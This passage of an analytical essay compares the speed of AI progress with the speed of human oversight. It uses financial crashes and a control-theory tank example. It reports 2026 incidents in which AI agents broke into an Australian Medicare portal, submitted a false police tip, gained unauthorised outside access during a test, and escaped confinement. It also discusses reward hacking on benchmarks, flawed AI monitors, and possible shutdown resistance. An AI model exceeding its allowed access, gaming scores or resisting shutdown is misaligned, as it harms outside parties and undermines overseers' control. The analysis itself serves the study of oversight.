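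Companies could slow capability research until safety caught up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown. Pachocki later proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. The experiments described earlier illustrate one drawback, because a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning would have the same pretraining loss as one that did not.

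A limit on a single model may also have little effect on research overall. In August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, and the computing power they used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. But they moved freed chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee it. Outsiders could then see whether chips had moved to safety work or only to a different kind of capability research.

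### What the models assume about goals

Growth models usually include no assumptions about the AI's goals. Forethought's equations treat AI researchers as a quantity of labour, so a thousand honest ones have the same effect as a thousand that would cheat if they got the chance. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that whether a powerful AI is good or bad depends on its goals, and that a rapid takeoff could be either. A high estimate of r therefore doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe.

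Misspecified goals could slow AI's self-improvement. An AI that did research and was rewarded for high benchmark scores might find ways to raise the scores without improving the software, as models have done on many programming tests. Its developer would then overestimate how fast progress was. But an AI that was good at real research and had a wrong goal could pass that goal on to its successors, deliberately or through the training data it wrote for them, and each generation would be better at pursuing it.

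Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the research to understand new developments or make sure they are safe. Their forecasts therefore describe how fast progress could go if people did not insist on keeping up with it. In the 2023 talk, Davidson hoped people would insist on this, and called human approval a sensible bottleneck.

The forecasts can show how far AI would advance while people correct a wrong goal. Suppose people need three months to notice that an AI has a wrong goal, find the cause and train a replacement. At the recent pace, AI would make three months of progress in that time. If progress were three times as fast, AI would advance as far as it now does in nine months. If it were ten times as fast, AI would advance as far as it now does in two and a half years, which is close to the gap of about three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

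## Records of automated systems that ran faster than their supervisors

Computers have already done damage faster than people could stop them. The best records come from finance, where programs trade thousands of times a second and regulators can reconstruct what they did. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2019) argues that computers are still far from their physical limits and describes two gaps that widen as they speed up. One is between computation and control, when a machine acts before whatever should steer it has responded. The other is between computation and the pace at which people decide what the goals should be. People might need months to agree on what a machine should have been doing, even if they stop it in time.

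Engineers can help people keep control of faster machines by building faster sensors and automatic brakes. Engineering does much less to speed up decisions about goals, which people make by arguing, investigating and voting.

### Why a late correction can make things worse

Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank at a marked level, and the water is 10 centimetres too high. Every minute, the controller reads the level and adds or removes enough water to cancel the whole error. This works at once if the reading is current, but with an old reading the controller keeps removing water after the level is right.

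| Minute | Error with a current reading (cm) | Reading one minute old | Reading two minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 40 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | −70 |

The water level rises and falls forever if the reading is one minute old, and if it is two minutes old, the swings grow until the tank overflows or runs dry. This happens even though every correction would have been right two minutes earlier.

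The controller can make the swings die out by correcting only part of the error at each step. With readings two steps old, it must correct less than about 62% of the error per step. With readings 1,000 steps old, the limit is about 0.16%. Making the tank run faster has the same effect as making the controller slower, since more steps pass before each reading arrives. A supervisor who falls far behind a machine can therefore make only very small corrections at each step without causing lasting swings.

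The tank is also a mild case because the water stays where it is between corrections, whereas a machine with a wrong goal keeps pursuing that goal while the supervisor waits for information.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices had been falling and buyers were becoming scarce. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

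Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the flash crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their findings. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives many of the timings, and ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) adds the timings for delayed prices.

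| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| From 2:44 | Prices published by the New York Stock Exchange for 1,665 securities run 5 to 20 seconds late, or more |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
| From 2:45 | Buyers disappear from the market for many individual shares, and a few shares trade for a cent |
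| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are close to where they were before the crash |

The company used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. The two rise and fall together on an ordinary day, but on 6 May fast traders who did not want to hold the contracts passed them back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep them. If volume rises from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, a program told to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 3,600, even if there are no more of those buyers than before. The sale took 19 minutes, whereas within the previous year the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

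By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to FOW, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had by then sold a net 80,000, while investors who wanted to increase theirs had bought about 50,000. Other traders had to hold the difference of about 30,000, and few would do so without a much lower price.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash of 6 May. They traded that day as they had on the three days before, holding few contracts and trading a great deal. Since they were just as fast on the days without a crash, speed alone could not have been enough to cause one. In a survey the study cites, however, over 80% of American financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors.

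According to the regulators, the cause was a bad instruction in a fragile market, and speed turned it into a crash that people had almost no time to interrupt. Later evidence complicates this account. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he never meant to fill. Prosecutors said such orders had added to the imbalance that day.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value for a few minutes, then recovered most of it. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. Trades closer to the earlier prices stood, so an investor who sold a $40 share for $20 did not get it back. There is no official total of individual investors' losses.

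The regulators released their main findings on 30 September, 147 days after a crash that lasted about half an hour. Until then, the public had no official account of which instructions had been wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

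Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones. An old part of it, called Power Peg, sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg but never deleted it, and later moved the counter elsewhere in the code.

| Date or New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg and leaves it on its servers |
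| 2005 | Knight moves the counter and does not retest Power Peg, which can no longer tell when to stop |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and orders meant for the new code activate Power Peg on the eighth server |
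| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven good servers, so Power Peg starts on those as well |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion in unintended purchases and $3.15 billion in unintended sales. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and merged with a competitor within a year.

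Knight's staff had the same trouble as the controller of the tank. Senior employees saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but the screen they relied on fell behind when trading was heavy and did not show the limits it was meant to help them watch. Their attempted repair would have made sense if the new code had been at fault, but it was not, and the repair spread the error to seven more servers.

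The wrong instruction and the speed both mattered. A clerk following the same instruction by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have placed 270 orders in 45 minutes, and a colleague would probably have noticed the error. The SEC observes that fast trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight could have stopped the program without slowing it down. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight also did not require a second technician to check the installation, a check that could have prevented the episode.

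A rule already required brokers to have automatic controls against such errors. More than fourteen months after the accident, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under that rule.

Knight's program had no score to maximise and did not search for anything. Its failure is evidence about how quickly errors can outpace people's ability to respond, but not about whether a misspecified goal leads to worse results when an AI is more capable. The program behind the flash crash is a little closer to that case, since it followed a proxy that stopped tracking what its owners cared about.

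### Price swings that nobody could have watched

In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for swings too brief for people to react to. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day. They cite evidence that a chess grandmaster takes about two-thirds of a second just to realise that she is in trouble.

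The pattern of price swings also changed at durations below about a second. Johnson and colleagues think people are too slow to take part at this speed, so programs respond only to one another. In their model, swings become large when many programs use a few similar strategies and so buy or sell together, even if none of the programs contains an error.

Price records show how long a swing lasted but not why it happened. A single large order can use up every nearby offer and move a price ten times in a fraction of a second without any interaction between programs. The study is therefore good evidence that markets produce swings too fast for humans to supervise, but weaker evidence that interactions among many programs cause them. The vast majority of these swings did no lasting harm to the market as a whole, which is partly why few people noticed them.

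### What a trading halt can fix

The five-second pause on 6 May was too short for anyone to think. It worked because it briefly stopped the programs from reacting to one another, and buyers came back. Such a pause narrows the gap between how fast programs act and how fast people can control them, and it works best when the programs' reactions to one another are causing the problem.

The pause did not change the instruction to the investment company's program, which resumed selling at 9% of volume when the pause ended and continued for more than five minutes as the market rose. The pause also applied only to the E-mini, while the crisis in individual shares was just beginning.

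A halt also needs a trigger, and Knight's error would have set off a price trigger in only some of the stocks involved. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC counted 37 of them in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did over half the trading. The rest of the damage was building up in Knight's own accounts. A limit on those accounts would have caught it, but would not have helped in the flash crash, which did not require any single firm to exceed its limits.

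Stopping also has to be safe. A market can close for five seconds, or for a day, at moderate cost. An automatic system that runs a power grid or flies an aircraft has no equally harmless way to stop, so its supervisor has to find a good action quickly instead of ending a bad one. And a halt affects only the machines that carry it out, so it would not stop a program already running on somebody else's computer.

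### How long people took to notice AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is harder to supervise than a trading program because it chooses its own steps. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

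The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, after failing to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs. It e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff read the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail was sent.

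*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. OpenAI apologises for the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and says it should have handled its response better.

The agent's speed barely affected this delay. If it had worked ten times more slowly, the break-in would have lasted perhaps ten hours, and OpenAI would still have found it weeks afterwards. The agent would have had to work about 1,300 times more slowly for the break-in to be still under way when OpenAI's review was done. Most of the delay occurred because nobody was looking for such behaviour at the time. A month passed between OpenAI's record of the breach and its e-mail because people were deciding what to do and whom to tell.

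A similar case occurred in Philadelphia. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, the model reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had treated the tip as spam and that they called the delay unacceptable.

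Submitting a form takes seconds even on a slow chip, so slower hardware would not have helped here either. The task was badly specified. It told the model to do things on random webpages, which would sooner or later include one where its actions had consequences, and gave too little guidance about which pages to leave alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes all the cases found as having minimal effect.

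A third incident took even longer to discover. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that Anthropic believed had no internet connection, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

| Incident | Date | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, within 54 days | 10 September, after 83 days |
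| Claude Haiku 4.5, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Between July and October | 7 October, after 81 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, outside organisation | January | August, after six to eight months | By 9 September |

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken longer to start. METR later found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

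Hardware also contributes to these delays because cheap computing power lets a company run billions of tests, far more than its staff could read, so a single bad run is easy to miss. The number of runs and copies overwhelmed the supervisors, who would have faced the same backlog if each agent had thought at human speed.

### Supervisors that are also machines

One solution is to automate the supervisors. A program that monitors an AI can run on the same chips as the AI, so better hardware speeds up both. This has worked well in finance. The pause in E-mini trading was automatic, and an automatic limit could have stopped Knight within seconds.

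Companies already use AI to supervise AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At a minute per transcript, reading the 9.2 million would have taken 77 people a year, and reading all 481 million in a year would have taken about 4,000 people. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

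But someone also has to specify the supervisor's goal. Knight needed only a rule to stop when the account passed $2 million. "Unauthorised access" is harder to define, because many agents have permission to use the internet and some have permission to attack test systems. Anthropic's first scan used signs of internet access as a proxy, which was sensible for break-ins over the internet but would miss harm that left no such sign. An earlier automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the January break-in because it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access.

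Rare events make the specification even harder. If a scanner wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, 481 million transcripts would produce 481,000 false alarms, or about 120,000 for every real break-in. Engineers can make the scanner less sensitive, but then it may miss real break-ins. A supervisor trained with a reward for every violation it reports will also learn to report too many, while one rewarded for agreeing with human reviewers may learn what convinces them.

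Using a model to supervise itself weakens the check. If two supervisors each miss one harmful action in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. A second supervisor adds nothing if it is a copy of the first with the same blind spot. The problem is worse if the supervisor shares a fault with the AI it watches, as might happen when Claude reviews Claude.

Specifying a supervisor's goal is often easier than specifying the goal of the AI it supervises. The supervisor has to recognise some actions that should never happen, rather than everything people value, and when in doubt it can stop and call a person. People can also measure its miss rate before anything goes wrong by planting fake violations and counting how many it catches, though only for the kinds of violations they think to plant.

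Automatic supervision does the most to close the gap between how fast AI systems compute and how fast people can control them. People must still decide whether an agent researching medical spending should be allowed to probe a government website at all. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, months after the breach that helped to prompt it. Faster monitoring would not have brought the debate forward much unless someone had also told the public sooner.

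### Buying time

People can slow down the systems they supervise instead of speeding up the supervisors. The easiest way is to remove an AI's access to the outside world until someone has checked it. After its review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders without slowing the AI, but makes the tests less like real use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would make leading AI companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

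The records from 2026 give a rough idea of what a wait of 60 to 90 days would achieve. Suppose a new model broke into someone's computers on the first day of the wait, and people took as long to respond as they did in Australia. The company would discover the break-in just before a 60-day wait ended, but the victim would not hear about it until day 83. A 90-day wait would include both events and leave a week to decide what to do. Neither wait would have been long enough for the January break-in. Companies would presumably look harder during a wait than they did in those cases, but if they didn't, the wait would achieve little.

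A fixed wait is most useful against the runaway progress described in the growth models, because a 60-day wait makes each cycle last at least 60 days however fast the chips become. If "much stronger" meant ten times better, a thousandfold improvement would take three steps, and a wait after each would add six to nine months. That delay would be large for a process that might otherwise take about a year, but small for one that takes thirteen years.

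The wait would restrict only one use of the model, so customers could still be using it in the meantime, and it could do harm there. A company might also split one large improvement into several smaller ones so that no version counted as much stronger than the last, so the law would need a good measure of strength. Companies in countries without such a law could keep going. The 60 to 90 days is a guess at how long people need, and they could improve it by keeping better records of how long they take to find faults they have planted.

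### From bounded accidents to existential risk

All these accidents had limits that did not depend on how well anyone responded. Knight could lose only what its owners and creditors had. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the flash crash because a trade is an entry in a record, whereas nobody can cancel an epidemic. The total losses therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would have to come through some process without such limits.

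The absence of a catastrophe so far also doesn't prove much. Anthropic found four break-ins, and none was a disaster. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, there would still have been a 41% chance of seeing none. The real chance was surely far lower, but only because of what the models could do and what they had access to, and both will change. The record is unavoidably biased too, since people can study only the accidents they survived.

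In October 2011, the trading firm Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in a live market. The SEC found that the firm fixed that fault without asking whether it could stop faulty orders in general. Ten months later, it lost about 60 times as much through a different fault. Knight had a strong financial interest in preventing such errors, but it drew too narrow a lesson from the first one. AI companies have Knight's example to learn from, but there is little reason to expect them to be immune to the same mistake.

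Knight's staff could also have disconnected the program from the market at any moment, but they spent 45 minutes looking for the fault while it kept trading. Nobody had written down who should disconnect it, or when. Arguments that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI tend to assume that they would do so as soon as it misbehaved.

Power Peg did nothing to prevent its own removal. A capable AI with a misspecified goal might resist removal, for the reasons given in the argument from instrumental convergence, and a 45-minute delay could then leave people unable to stop it. Financial records contain no case of a system that did so. The attack on Hugging Face is closer, because those agents escaped their confinement, but it does not show how they would have responded to a determined attempt to shut them down.
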